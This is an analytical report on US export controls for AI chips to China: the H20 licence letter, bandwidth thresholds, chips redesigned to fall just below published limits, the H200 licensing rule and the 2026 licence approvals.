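The Trump administration restricted the H20 with an "is informed" letter rather than by rewriting 3A090. The government had used the same kind of letter in August 2022 for the A100 and H100. The H20 still fell below every published limit, but Nvidia now needed a licence to ship it to China.

Nvidia (2025) described the terms in a filing to investors. The requirement covered the H20 and any other circuits "achieving the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, or combination thereof". It applied to China, including Hong Kong and Macau, to other countries under a US arms embargo, and to companies anywhere with a headquarters or ultimate parent in those places. The government said it was concerned that buyers might use the chips in a supercomputer in China or divert them to one. Fortune (2025) reported that the new controls also covered AMD's MI308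 and equivalent chips.

This was the first time the government had used memory bandwidth to decide whether an AI chip needed a licence. The letter also avoided a weakness of the 2022 rule, which had covered only chips that exceeded both of its limits. Now either high memory bandwidth or fast links were enough to require a licence.

The requirement took effect immediately, and Kress complained that Nvidia had no grace period to sell its inventory. Other chipmakers, customers and Congress can't read the terms of such a letter unless someone discloses them.

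The secrecy caused some confusion. The government had told Nvidia of the licence requirement on 9 April, but on 14 April Senator Elizabeth Warren (2025), the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, wrote to protest at reports that the Commerce Department had paused its plan to restrict the H20. The pause had reportedly followed a dinner with President Trump, at $1 million a head, where Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, promised to build more data centres in the United States. On the day Warren wrote, the government told Nvidia that the requirement would last for "the indefinite future". Nvidia disclosed both government messages the next day.

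### How much bandwidth was too much

Nvidia's filing gives no limits in gigabytes per second. The most specific figures are in the Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence (GAIN AI) Act, which the Senate passed in October 2025 as part of its annual defence bill. The table compares the H20 with the GAIN AI bill's thresholds, as listed by Tom's Hardware.

| | H20 | Threshold in the GAIN AI Act |
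|---|---|---|
| TPP | 2,368 | 2,400 |
| Performance density | about 2.9 | 3.2 |
| Memory bandwidth, gigabytes per second | 4,000 | 1,400 |
| Interconnect bandwidth, gigabytes per second | 1,028 | 1,100 |
| Memory and interconnect combined, gigabytes per second | 5,028 | 1,700 |

The H20 falls under the GAIN AI Act because of its memory. It stays below the bill's thresholds for computing power, density and interconnect, even counting its PCIe connection. Transformer's *What the GAIN AI Act could mean for chip exports* describes the measure as an attempt to deal with Trump's later decision to allow H20 sales.

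The bill sets bandwidth thresholds for memory, the interconnect and the two combined, the same three categories as in the terms Nvidia disclosed. This suggests that the drafters may have copied the numbers from the government's letters, but one detail counts against it. Read literally, Nvidia's filing describes chips that match the H20, whose memory bandwidth is nearly three times the bill's threshold. A chip with 3,000 gigabytes per second would exceed the bill's limit but might not be covered by the letter.

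The evidence that BIS now uses these two measures is much stronger than the evidence for the numbers. John Moolenaar (2025), the Republican chair of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wrote in August that BIS "already uses" interconnect speed and memory bandwidth to control AI chips. Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report* (2026) also lists both among the parameters of the controls on China.

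### The supercomputer rule

The H20 was outside 3A090, so the government based the licence requirement on how buyers might use the chip. The separate rule on supercomputers in China covers many ordinary products that exporters can otherwise ship there freely, including chips in the same lower control entry as the H20.

Under the rule, a system counts as a supercomputer if it reaches 100 petaflops on 64-bit numbers, or 200 on 32-bit numbers, within 41,600 cubic feet (about 1,180 cubic metres). That is roughly the volume of a 6,400-square-foot room as tall as a server rack. The volume may include the empty space between racks.

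An exporter breaks the rule only if it knows what the buyer will do. Under the export regulations, knowledge includes being aware of a "high probability" that the buyer will do it, and regulators can infer knowledge if a company deliberately ignores the facts. An exporter that sees warning signs, which BIS calls red flags, must investigate before shipping. An "is informed" letter ends any dispute over what the seller knew, because BIS has told the company that it needs a licence.

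### Did the H20 orders break it?

Shortly before Nvidia's disclosure, IFP had published an analysis urging BIS to send such a letter. IFP argued that the $16 billion of H20 orders from ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent were probably already illegal. It calculated that about 2,700 H20s make a supercomputer, so the three companies would have to divide their 1.3 million chips among at least 494 separate sites to stay within the rule. Companies prefer to build a few large AI data centres because big clusters train models more efficiently.

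The figure of 2,700 is 200 petaflops divided by 74 trillion operations per second, the H20's rate for TF32. Nvidia's tensor cores use this format to speed up arithmetic, and despite its name, it keeps only 19 bits of each number. At the H20's rate for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, which IFP also lists, the threshold would be about 4,500 chips. IFP does not explain why it counts TF32 as the rule's "single-precision (32-bit)" arithmetic.

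The orders are so large that the choice makes little difference. Even at 4,500 chips per site, the companies would need almost 300 sites. IFP also checked whether a cluster would fit within the definition's 41,600 cubic feet. Assuming eight chips to a server, four servers to a rack and two rows of racks with aisles, it found that 2,700 H20s would take up about 15,300 cubic feet and 4,500 would take up about 25,700. A company could try to comply by leaving more space between its racks, but it would have to spread the smaller cluster over nearly three times its normal volume.

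The choice matters much more for IFP's evidence of past violations:

- **DeepSeek.** IFP thought the cluster of 2,048 H800s that trained V3 had probably broken the rule. At the TF32 rate, the cluster has a peak of about 1,000 petaflops, five times the threshold. At the ordinary 32-bit rate it has about 137, which is below it.
- **Tencent.** IFP inferred that Tencent had trained Hunyuan-Large on more than 2,700 H20s, because four to nine months seemed implausibly slow. With 4,500 chips the same run would take about 67 to 151 days, so Tencent could have finished in a reasonable time without reaching the threshold.

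IFP therefore had a good case that orders this large were a red flag, but a weaker case that any company had already built an illegal supercomputer with the chips. Its editor's note, added after Nvidia's disclosure, says the government had told Nvidia that H20 exports violate the supercomputer restrictions, but Nvidia's filing mentions only a risk that buyers may use the chips in violation of those restrictions.

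### What the requirement cost Nvidia

Nvidia first expected to take charges of up to $5.5 billion for H20 stock and purchase commitments it could no longer use. It booked $4.5 billion because it was able to reuse some of the materials. According to Nvidia (2025), it had sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter before the letter arrived. At about $12,000 each, that is roughly 380,000 chips in just over ten weeks. The letter blocked another $2.5 billion of sales that quarter, and Nvidia expected to lose about $8 billion of sales in the next.

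Kress said in May that the H20 had no market outside China, but on Nvidia's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), in August, she reported a sale of about $650 million of H20s to a customer elsewhere. Nvidia also reversed $180 million of its earlier write-down.

In May, Huang told investors that the ban had ended Nvidia's business in China with Hopper, the H20's chip family. "We cannot reduce Hopper further to comply," he said. But Tom's Hardware, citing Reuters, had earlier reported in *Nvidia readies cut-down HGX H20 GPU for China* that Nvidia planned to release an H20 with less memory by July.

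Huang was probably making a commercial judgement, since Nvidia could physically have disabled more of the chip. The H20's 96 gigabytes of memory and 4,000 gigabytes per second correspond to six memory stacks of the kind the H100 uses. If the letter's limits were those in the GAIN AI Act, Nvidia could have kept only two stacks, with 32 gigabytes of memory and about 1,330 gigabytes per second. The combined limit would then have left less than 370 gigabytes per second for all the links. Nvidia had already removed 85 per cent of the H100's computing power, and fast memory and links were the main reasons to buy what remained. Nvidia used other chip families for its next attempts at a compliant product.

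### The July reversal

The ban lasted about three months. On 14 July 2025 Huang announced that the administration had approved H20 sales to China, according to AP News' *Nvidia's CEO says it has approval to sell its H20 AI computer* (2025). The licence requirement stayed in place, but the government was now willing to grant licences and began reviewing Nvidia's applications in late July.

Huang and other technology leaders had lobbied Trump for the change. Huang mainly argued that the ban would not stop Chinese AI. Fortune (2025) reported that in May he called the policy's assumption that China could not make AI chips "clearly wrong". He told investors that half the world's AI researchers were in China and that whichever company's chips they used would be well placed to lead globally. In his view, keeping American chips out only protected Chinese chipmakers from competition. Nvidia also had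 a financial interest, since it expected the Chinese market to grow to nearly $50 billion.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick played down what China would gain, saying it was getting only Nvidia's "4th best" AI chip, according to a CNBC report cited by the Congressional Research Service. That ranking makes sense for computing power, but the H20 has more memory bandwidth than the H100, and its memory bandwidth had brought it under export controls in April.

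The United States and China were also negotiating over trade. That month BIS dropped licence requirements on chip design software after China agreed to resume licensing exports of rare earth magnets to American companies. Tom's Hardware called Nvidia's hardware and the controls on it a key bargaining tool in the talks. Former officials objected that the United States had previously refused to negotiate over export controls because it treated them as a matter of national security.

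Moolenaar, who had supported the April ban, wrote to Lutnick on 18 July to oppose the reversal. In the letter, published by the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025), he argued that the H20 was much better than anything Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers could produce, particularly in memory. Five Democratic senators, including Warren and the minority leader, Chuck Schumer, wrote to Lutnick ten days later.

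Huang and Moolenaar were partly arguing about different things. Huang was right that China could make AI chips, but Moolenaar's argument was about the chips' memory. Huawei could also supply only a fraction of the chips Chinese companies wanted.

IFP had also objected in April that Nvidia could not make enough chips for everyone, so each H20 for China used manufacturing capacity that could have gone to American buyers. This argument gained some support in July, when Nvidia told Chinese customers that it could not quickly make more H20s because its manufacturer, TSMC, had no free capacity, according to a report in The Information cited by S&P Global. The GAIN AI Act would have addressed the issue by giving American customers first claim on advanced chips. The text in the Congressional Record (2025) would have required BIS to deny a licence to any seller that did not certify, among other things,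 that it was not offering foreign buyers better prices or terms. Nvidia replied that it never deprives American customers to serve the rest of the world.

### Fifteen per cent of revenue

In August 2025 BIS approved sales of the H20 and AMD's MI308 on terms that would give the US government 15 per cent of the proceeds. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent presented the arrangement as a model, according to Fortune (2025). Nvidia described it more cautiously. Kress said at the end of August that officials had "expressed an expectation" of receiving the money but had not published a regulation requiring it.

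The Congressional Research Service identified two possible legal problems with the payment. If it was a tax, it could be unconstitutional, because the Constitution forbids the federal government to tax exports, though it allows user fees. If it was a fee for a licence, it could break the export control statute, which forbids BIS to charge fees for considering or issuing export licences. The Service said the answer would depend on facts that were still emerging.

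Nvidia warned investors that a government request for a share of revenue could lead to litigation, raise its costs and help competitors that had no such arrangement. The government later agreed to license the H200, a faster chip, and planned to collect money through an import tariff instead of a revenue share.

The arrangement also weakened the government's stated reason for the controls. In April it had required licences because of the risk that the chips would end up in Chinese supercomputers. A payment to the US Treasury does not reduce that risk. Conditions on the size of each buyer's clusters, or inspections of its data centres, would have been more relevant. The Congressional Research Service noted that Congress could respond by barring BIS from sharing in the profits of licensed sales or by explicitly allowing it to charge fees.

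The licences produced little revenue to share. Nvidia had shipped nothing under them by 27 August, although Kress thought it could sell $2 billion to $5 billion of H20s in the following quarter if political problems eased. Its H20 revenue under the licences totalled about $60 million, equivalent to roughly 5,000 chips at $12,000 each. Fifteen per cent of that revenue would be $9 million.

### Beijing discourages buyers

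Chinese companies were eager to buy H20s in the spring, but by the time the licences arrived, their government opposed the purchases. At the end of July, China's cybersecurity regulator summoned Nvidia over the chip's security. In August, the authorities urged companies to avoid the H20, according to a Bloomberg report cited by the Congressional Research Service.

Members of Congress had proposed that AI chips include features such as location tracking to catch smugglers. In its May 2026 quarterly report, Nvidia says that after these proposals appeared, China publicly questioned whether the H20 had built-in vulnerabilities, which discouraged customers. Nvidia denied that its chips had any. The Congressional Research Service suggested that China might be using the issue to press for technical disclosures and more advanced chips. China was also reportedly asking Washington to relax its limits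 on high-bandwidth memory, which Huawei needed for its own AI chips.

When China's antitrust regulator approved Nvidia's purchase of the networking company Mellanox in 2020, it set conditions on how Nvidia treated Chinese customers. In September 2025 the regulator published a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken those conditions by selling degraded products in China to comply with US export controls.

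A Chinese government agency has also endorsed new data-centre standards for computing performance per watt and per unit of memory bandwidth. If China enforced a minimum for the second measure, a chip like the H20 would do very badly because it has so little computing power relative to its memory bandwidth, a combination the October 2023 limits had encouraged.

Nvidia says it can't currently "create and deliver a competitive product" for Chinese data centres that both governments will approve. In August 2026, a year after the first H20 licences, Nvidia (2026) was still assuming no revenue from data-centre computing chips in China.

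## Other chips fitted to the limits

Other companies also redesigned chips around the US limits, and Nvidia did the same with products it did not sell for data centres. Intel and the Chinese designer Biren slowed the links on their AI chips to get below the 2022 limit. Nvidia cut down gaming cards to meet the limit on computing power, and later a workstation card to meet a limit on memory bandwidth that the government had never published.

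The table lists six of these products. Some of its figures come from calculations explained below.

| Product | Quantity limited | Limit | Original | Reduced version | Margin below the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biren BR100 | Total transfer rate, gigabytes per second | 600 | 640 | 576 | 4.0% |
| Intel Gaudi 2 for China | Total transfer rate, gigabytes per second | 600 | 664 | 589 | 1.8% |
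| Nvidia RTX 4090D | TPP | 4,800 | 5,286 | about 4,710 | 1.9% |
| Nvidia RTX 5090D | TPP | 4,800 | about 6,700 | about 4,750 | 1.0% |
| Nvidia RTX 5090 DD, as leaked | Memory bandwidth, gigabytes per second | 1,400 | 1,792 | 1,344 | 4.0% |
| Nvidia RTX Pro 6000D | Memory bandwidth, gigabytes per second | 1,400 | about 1,792 | 1,398 | 0.1% |

All six are within about 4 per cent of the limit, as the H20, L20 and L2 were.

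### Slower links at Biren and Intel

Biren designed the BR100 in China but relied on TSMC, in Taiwan, to make it. The US rules still applied because they cover some foreign-made chips whose production depends on American technology. TSMC was unsure whether Biren's chips complied with the October 2022 rule and suspended work for the company, according to TechNode's *Alibaba and Biren slow chip performance to bypass US sanctions* (2022), a summary of a Financial Times report. Biren then reportedly lowered the BR100's transfer rate from 640 gigabytes per second to 576. Alibaba was also redesigning its chips to run slower.

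Slowing the links was the easier way for Biren to comply. The research firm SemiAnalysis judged in *How China's Biren Is Attempting To Evade US Sanctions* that even the BR104, with about half the BR100's specifications, was firmly above the limit on computing power.

But it was unclear how to count the links. A Biren engineer told the Financial Times that there were "several ways" to calculate the transfer rate. The BR104's total depends on whether an inactive link is included. By SemiAnalysis's figures, the chip's active external links carry 384 gigabytes per second, well below the limit of 600. Adding the inactive link, which was designed to join two dies and carries 896 gigabytes per second, brings the total to 1,280, more than twice the limit. Because the 2022 rule also covered chips that were "programmable to have" the stated rate, the BR104's status could depend on whether anyone could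 turn the inactive link back on.

Taipei Times reported in October 2022 that Biren believed it was complying with the law, but Biren also had to convince its manufacturer, TSMC. TSMC had little reason to take a risk for its Chinese customers, since an analyst at the research firm Bernstein expected the new controls to cost it only 0.4 per cent of the next year's sales. In October 2023 BIS put Biren on the Entity List. Suppliers then needed a licence to deal with Biren, so adjusting a chip's specifications was no longer enough.

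Intel made a similar cut to Gaudi 2, an AI chip that connects to other chips through Ethernet ports. The version it launched in China in July 2023 had 21 ports instead of 24. Each port carries 25 gigabytes per second counting both directions, so the ports' combined bandwidth fell from 600 to 525. The PCIe connection adds 64, for a total of 589. A 22nd port would have brought the total to 614, over the limit, so Intel kept as many ports as the rule allowed. This version also lost its exemption when BIS dropped the link condition in October 2023. Intel later planned reduced versions of its next chip, Gaudi 3, for China.

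### Gaming cards and the data-centre exemption

The October 2023 limits on computing power are looser for gaming cards than for data-centre chips. Under a note in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), entry 3A090 covers a chip with a TPP below 4,800 only if its maker designs or markets it for data centres. A gaming card below 4,800 is therefore exempt from the limits on performance density.

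The RTX 4090, Nvidia's fastest gaming card at the time, was slightly too powerful for the exemption. IT Services Circle's *NVIDIA Introduces RTX 4090 D* puts its TPP at 5,286, and Jon Peddie Research's *Nvidia 24GB RTX 4090D Dragon for China* also puts the card 10 per cent over the limit. Nvidia released a slower card, the RTX 4090D, in December 2023 rather than rely on the notification exception for each order.

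The RTX 4090D has 456 tensor cores, compared with 512 on the original RTX 4090, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA's Cut-Down GeForce RTX 4090D For China Is Now Official*. Both cards have the same maximum clock speed, so TPP should fall in proportion to the number of tensor cores, to about 4,710. Nvidia switched off 14 of the card's 128 processor blocks. Switching off 12 would have been enough to meet the export limit, giving a TPP of about 4,790.

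Switching off whole blocks also removed 11 per cent of the ordinary cores that draw a game's graphics. Nvidia's Chinese website showed both cuts, although an early reviewer had claimed that Nvidia had cut only the tensor cores and that games ran as fast as before. The price was 12,999 yuan (about $1,835), the same as the original card's launch price in China.

The RTX 4090D uses the same die design as the L20, the data-centre card that Nvidia cut to a TPP of 1,912. Because of the exemption, Nvidia could sell the RTX 4090D as a gaming card with nearly two and a half times as much computing power. If Nvidia had marketed it for data centres, its performance density of about 7.7 would have put it among the most tightly controlled chips.

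With the next generation, Nvidia cut AI performance but left the gaming hardware unchanged. The RTX 5090D, launched in China in January 2025, has the same 21,760 ordinary cores, 32 gigabytes of memory and 1,792 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth as the RTX 5090. HotHardware's *How NVIDIA Allegedly Plans To Dodge Blackwell AI Chip Export Restrictions* gives its AI performance as 2,375 trillion operations per second, compared with 3,352 trillion for the original. That is a 29 per cent reduction, although the article calls it 70 per cent, which is roughly the share of performance that remained.

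Those advertised rates are for 4-bit numbers with sparsity, so the dense rates are half as high. For the RTX 5090D, 1,187.5 trillion operations per second multiplied by 4 bits gives a TPP of 4,750. The RTX 5090's TPP is about 6,700 by the same method. To stay under the export limit, the Chinese card's advertised rate had to be below 2,400 trillion operations per second, and Nvidia chose a rate 1 per cent below that.

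The exemption depends on how a maker designs and markets a chip, but buyers can use the chip however they like. Resellers in China fit smuggled RTX 5090s with coolers suited to servers and expand their memory to as much as 128 gigabytes, according to Tom's Hardware's *Exploring the RTX Pro 6000D, Nvidia's China-only GPU*. Those modifications make little sense for gaming. The same resellers could modify an RTX 5090D, which BIS allowed into China because it was a gaming card.

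### Fitting cards to a limit on memory bandwidth

The RTX 5090D's unchanged memory became a problem in April 2025, when the US government's letters to chipmakers made memory bandwidth a reason to require an export licence. Within weeks there were reports that Nvidia was stopping deliveries of the card to China. In June, 3DTested's *Nvidia reportedly plans new RTX 5090 DD variant for China* described a leaked specification for a replacement with the same number of cores but only 24 gigabytes of memory. Its memory connection was 384 bits wide instead of 512, and each lane carried 28 gigabits per second, giving a memory bandwidth of 1,344 gigabytes per second, a quarter less than the RTX 5090D's.

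The RTX Pro 6000D came even closer to the reported limit. Nvidia developed this card for China, partly to replace the H20, and began shipping it in September 2025. It belongs to Blackwell, the chip family that followed Hopper, and is a cut-down version of the RTX Pro 6000, a professional graphics card. *Nvidia’s new RTX6000D chip for China finds little favor with major firms* (2025), a Reuters report published by CP24, gives its memory bandwidth as 1,398 gigabytes per second, "just below the 1.4 terabyte threshold" in the April restrictions.

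This is the best public evidence that the letters contained a limit of about 1,400. If they had covered only chips that matched the H20, as Nvidia's filing suggested, Nvidia could have kept the card's original memory, which was less than half as fast as the H20's.

The card's exact memory bandwidth is somewhat uncertain because Nvidia did not publish formal specifications. In May 2025, Heise's *Cat and mouse* reported that the planned chip would reach 1,700 to 1,800 gigabytes per second, about the same as the uncut card. Club386's *Nvidia RTX 6000D teardown shows 84GB VRAM using 3GB memory chips* found four fewer memory chips than the original's 32, and a narrower connection to them. Removing four chips would alone lower the bandwidth by an eighth, to about 1,570 gigabytes per second. To reach the 1,398 that Reuters reported, Nvidia must also have slowed the remaining memory by about a tenth.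 Nvidia would have had little technical reason to do this, so if the Reuters figure is right, the company probably chose the speed to satisfy the export limit.

The RTX Pro 6000D also appears to depend on the exemption for products not meant for data centres. Club386 lists its computing rate as 97 trillion operations per second, the rate for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. That gives a TPP of about 3,100, even without counting the card's faster tensor cores. This is above the 2,400 ceiling for a single-die data-centre chip, so Nvidia must have either classified the card as a workstation product or used the notification exception.

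Whether this was a workstation card is debatable. Tom's Hardware calls it one, but HotHardware describes it as "server-class", and the expected customers included Alibaba and ByteDance, which run some of China's largest data centres.

### Weak demand for the RTX Pro 6000D

Investment banks expected large sales of the RTX Pro 6000D. JPMorgan predicted that Nvidia would produce 1.5 million in the second half of 2025, and Morgan Stanley expected 2 million in the pipeline. But when shipments began in September, two people with knowledge of procurement talks told Reuters that demand was lukewarm and that some big technology companies had decided not to order any. The two people also said the card was expensive for what it did.

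Its price was about 50,000 yuan, or $7,000. For writing text, where memory bandwidth matters most, it compared badly with the alternatives:

| | Approximate price | Memory bandwidth, gigabytes per second | Bandwidth per $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX Pro 6000D | $7,000 | 1,398 | 200 |
| H20 | $10,000 to $12,000 | 4,000 | 333 to 400 |
| Smuggled RTX 5090 | $3,500 | 1,792 | 512 |

The RTX 5090 needed an export licence for China, but resellers there offered it openly, and it was faster than the RTX Pro 6000D in sample tests. It is also cheaper, but unless a reseller expands its memory, it has much less than the 6000D, which partly offsets its advantage for large models.

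The RTX Pro 6000D also lacks NVLink. A model with 70 billion parameters stored at 16 bits takes up 140 gigabytes, so it needs at least two of these 84-gigabyte cards, which would have to exchange data over the much slower PCIe connection. Two H20s could hold the same model and exchange data over NVLink.

Chinese companies had another reason to wait, because they hoped for deliveries of the H20, which the US government had agreed to license in July, and for permission to buy the B30A, a faster Blackwell chip.

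On 17 September, a day after the Reuters report, Bloomberg's *China Orders Firms to Stop Buying Nvidia AI Chip, FT Says* (2025) relayed a Financial Times report that China's internet regulator had told companies to stop testing the card and cancel their orders. Several companies had indicated they would order tens of thousands.

Tom's Hardware suggested that the regulator's order might be the real reason for the weak demand. Companies may have held back because they knew it was coming, but the card's poor value is enough to explain many companies' reluctance. Even without the order, the tens of thousands of cards planned were far fewer than the banks had forecast.

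### AMD's MI309 and MI308

AMD's first reported attempt at a weaker chip for China failed because the chip was still too fast. In March 2024, Lee and Hawkins reported in *AMD, like Nvidia, tried to make a weaker chip* that AMD had hoped for approval because the chip performed below the version it sold elsewhere, but US officials said AMD would need a licence to sell it. The South China Morning Post's *US blocks AMD from selling AI chip tailored for China without licence* identifies the chip as the MI309.

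Because the export limits are absolute, being slower than the original did not earn the chip an exemption.

A different AMD chip, the MI308, did reach China. It is unclear how far below the limits it was. Like the H20, it came under the new licence requirements in April 2025. AMD took $800 million in inventory and related charges in the second quarter because of the controls and reported no MI308 revenue from China in the third. In November its chief executive, Lisa Su, said the company had received some licences but was still assessing demand, according to TrendForce.

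Sales resumed in the fourth quarter, when AMD reported about $390 million of MI308 revenue from China. It also reversed about $360 million of its earlier charges, which left a net cost of about $440 million for the year.

AMD earned more than six times as much from licensed MI308s in one quarter as Nvidia did from licensed H20s, whose sales totalled about $60 million. This is surprising, since Nvidia had been by far the more popular supplier in China. Beijing's campaign against the H20 may explain part of the difference.

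### The B30A needed permission

Nvidia's B30A was also a reduced Blackwell chip for China, but Nvidia did not try to fit it below the published limits. Tom's Hardware lists its reported specifications as 144 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, NVLink and up to six times the H20's performance, at twice the price. If that means six times the computing rate, its TPP would be about 14,200, nearly three times the main limit of 4,800.

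Nvidia could therefore sell the B30A only if the government granted a licence. President Trump had hinted for months that he might allow a downgraded Blackwell chip. After he met Xi Jinping of China in South Korea in autumn 2025, officials said the two leaders had not discussed Blackwell. On 4 November the White House press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, said the most advanced Blackwell chip was "not something we're interested in selling to China at this time", The Wire China reported.

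Two days later, Liu reported in *U.S. to Block Nvidia’s Sale of Scaled-Back AI Chips to China* that the White House had told other parts of the government it would not allow sales of the reduced version either. Nvidia had already given samples to several Chinese customers, according to Business Recorder's *US to block Nvidia’s sale of scaled-down AI chips to China* (2025). The chip could also train large language models, a use the 2023 limits were meant to hinder.

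A further cut might have made the chip more acceptable to the White House, but the government could still refuse to allow its export unless Nvidia brought it below the limits, as it had with the A800 and H20.

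## The H200: limits set above an existing chip

On 8 December 2025, about a month after the White House refused to allow Nvidia's reduced Blackwell chip, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 in China. This was the same chip Nvidia sold in the United States, not a version reduced for export, and its TPP was more than three times the main limit in entry 3A090. McGuire calls it the most powerful AI chip the United States has ever approved for export to China.

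The announcement also covered AMD's MI325X and set a 25 per cent fee for the US government, according to a legal analysis on JD Supra. Five weeks later, BIS published a rule with new limits that both chips fell below. Chipmakers had designed earlier products to comply with export limits, but this time the government set the limits to fit chips already on sale.

### What an H200 adds to an H20

The H200 has the same Hopper processor as the H100, and therefore the same TPP of about 15,800, but it has newer memory, with a capacity of 141 gigabytes and a bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second. The H200 has 6.7 times the H20's computing power, 1.2 times its memory bandwidth and the same NVLink bandwidth.

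The H200 is therefore only slightly better than the H20 at generating text for a few users, where memory bandwidth limits speed. Its advantage is much larger for long prompts, large batches and training, which need a lot of arithmetic. At 16-bit precision, memory bandwidth limits the H200 until a task needs about 206 operations for each byte read from memory, compared with 37 for the H20.

### The ceilings

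The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) took effect on 15 January. It applies to chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a "total DRAM bandwidth" below 6,500 gigabytes per second, and gives the H200 and MI325X as examples. The total covers DRAM, the type of working memory that GPUs use, both inside the chip's package and mounted beside it, so a maker can't lower the figure by moving memory outside the package.

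| | TPP | Margin below the ceiling | Memory bandwidth, gigabytes per second | Margin below the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | about 15,800 | 25% | 4,800 | 26% |
| MI325X | about 20,900 | under 0.5% | 6,000 | 8% |
| January 2026 ceiling | 21,000 | | 6,500 | |

The H200 is well below both ceilings, but the MI325X is only just below the first. The MI325X performs about 1,307 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of about 20,900. BIS evidently set the first ceiling by rounding up the TPP of the faster of the two chips in the December announcement. Nvidia's B300, with a TPP of about 55,900, is far above that ceiling.

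The limits in 3A090 still apply alongside the new ceilings, so an exporter needs a licence for an H200, but BIS now reviews the application case by case instead of presuming that it will refuse. A chip that reaches either new ceiling stays under the presumption of denial, so cutting one specification, which was enough in 2022, is not always enough now. The rule was the first in which BIS published a memory bandwidth limit for these chips, nine months after its unpublished letters on the H20.

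The lenient review covers only exports from the United States to users in China and Macau. BIS still presumes it will refuse shipments from other countries and sales to Chinese companies' operations elsewhere.

### Conditions on a licence

To qualify for case-by-case review, an exporter has to certify or document the following:

- Exports of the product to China and Macau will total no more than half of the computing power that the exporter has shipped to US customers in the same product since its launch.
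- The exports will not delay any US customer's order for advanced chips, or take manufacturing capacity from similar or better chips meant for US users.
- The chips are not for military, intelligence or weapons use, and no barred party will have remote access to them.
- The buyer screens its own customers. The exporter must give BIS a list of intended cloud customers from China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran.
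- A buyer that rents out computing power will not pass on the parameters of models trained on the chips to undisclosed users without permission from BIS.
- The buyer has physical security at the site, which the exporter must describe.
- An independent laboratory in the United States will test every shipment, although it may test a sample of the chips.

Under the volume condition, a chip that Nvidia made only for China would have an export limit of zero, because the limit is half of US sales and the chip would have none. According to BIS's summary, the rule also requires that the chip was commercially available in the United States when the rule came out. The B30A, which Nvidia designed for China, could not have met either condition, whatever its specifications. Nor could Nvidia design a new China-only chip to use the room between the H200's 15,800 and the ceiling of 21,000.

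Testing is stricter than under the 2022 rule, which let BIS rely on the highest value in a maker's brochure. The laboratory must confirm the chip's TPP, memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth and memory capacity. It must be headquartered in the United States and have no financial stake in the sale.

The conditions on what happens after delivery are harder to check. BIS says it will confirm that certifications are accurate by whatever methods it considers appropriate, but the rule doesn't set up an inspection system in China. Read literally, the condition on model parameters would stop a Chinese cloud company from openly publishing a model it had trained on its H200s, unless BIS agreed.

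### The 25 per cent tariff

TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so the chips would not normally pass through the United States on the way to China. The rule requires US testing and covers only exports from US territory, so the chips must enter the country first, and the government can collect its money when they do. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) notes that the administration raised tariffs in parallel on semiconductors covered by the same performance thresholds.

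A tariff has a clearer legal basis than the 15 per cent revenue share on the H20, because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports but allows them on imports. Critics could still argue that a tariff on chips only passing through the United States is an export tax in practice.

### Approvals for 879,868 chips

BIS normally keeps licence applications confidential. On 19 November 2026 Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a power in the export control statute to publish them. According to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026), companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, and BIS had approved about a quarter of them. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) gives the exact number approved. The approvals ran from December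 2025 to May 2026.

EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) lists how many chips some of the buyers could purchase. ByteDance and Tencent could each buy 150,000 through their companies, half from Nvidia and half from AMD. Alibaba, the ride-hailing company DiDi and the video company Kuaishou had approval for 75,000 each, Baidu for 43,000 and the carmaker BYD for 4,000. These add up to 572,000, about two-thirds of the total.

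If all 879,868 chips were H200s, they would have as much computing power as 5.9 million H20s, about six times the number that IFP thought China had in April 2025. But the tables, dated 11 May 2026, mark the transactions "Approved, not shipped".

Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD are all on the Defense Department's 2026 list of alleged Chinese military companies, although Inquisitr reports that some buyers were added only after BIS had approved their licences. Being on the list did not automatically disqualify a company, because the rule uses a separate test: it excludes military end users as the export regulations define them. The committee also alleged that Nvidia had asked to rely on possible chip-smuggling fronts to help make its sales.

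The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports, citing three people familiar with the matter, that BIS head Jeffrey Kessler pressed staff to speed up H200 approvals.

### Beijing lets in a few

The US licences had little effect at first, because Chinese companies also needed approval for each purchase from the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency. In January David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, said China was "rejecting" the H200 (Roy, 2026, *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*). On 14 July Kessler told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that only a "trivial" quantity of chips had shipped under the licences (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*).

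The first substantial deliveries came in August, when ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 H200s. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*, which cites the Financial Times, adds that Beijing wanted companies to keep most of their allowance outside the mainland and directed them towards Hong Kong. Tom's Hardware also reports that Hong Kong can't power the chips. At 700 watts per chip, a data centre with 100,000 H200s would need 70 megawatts before cooling and other equipment.

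By early November, about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters report citing two people familiar with the matter. Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. Others had obtained small quantities through intermediaries.

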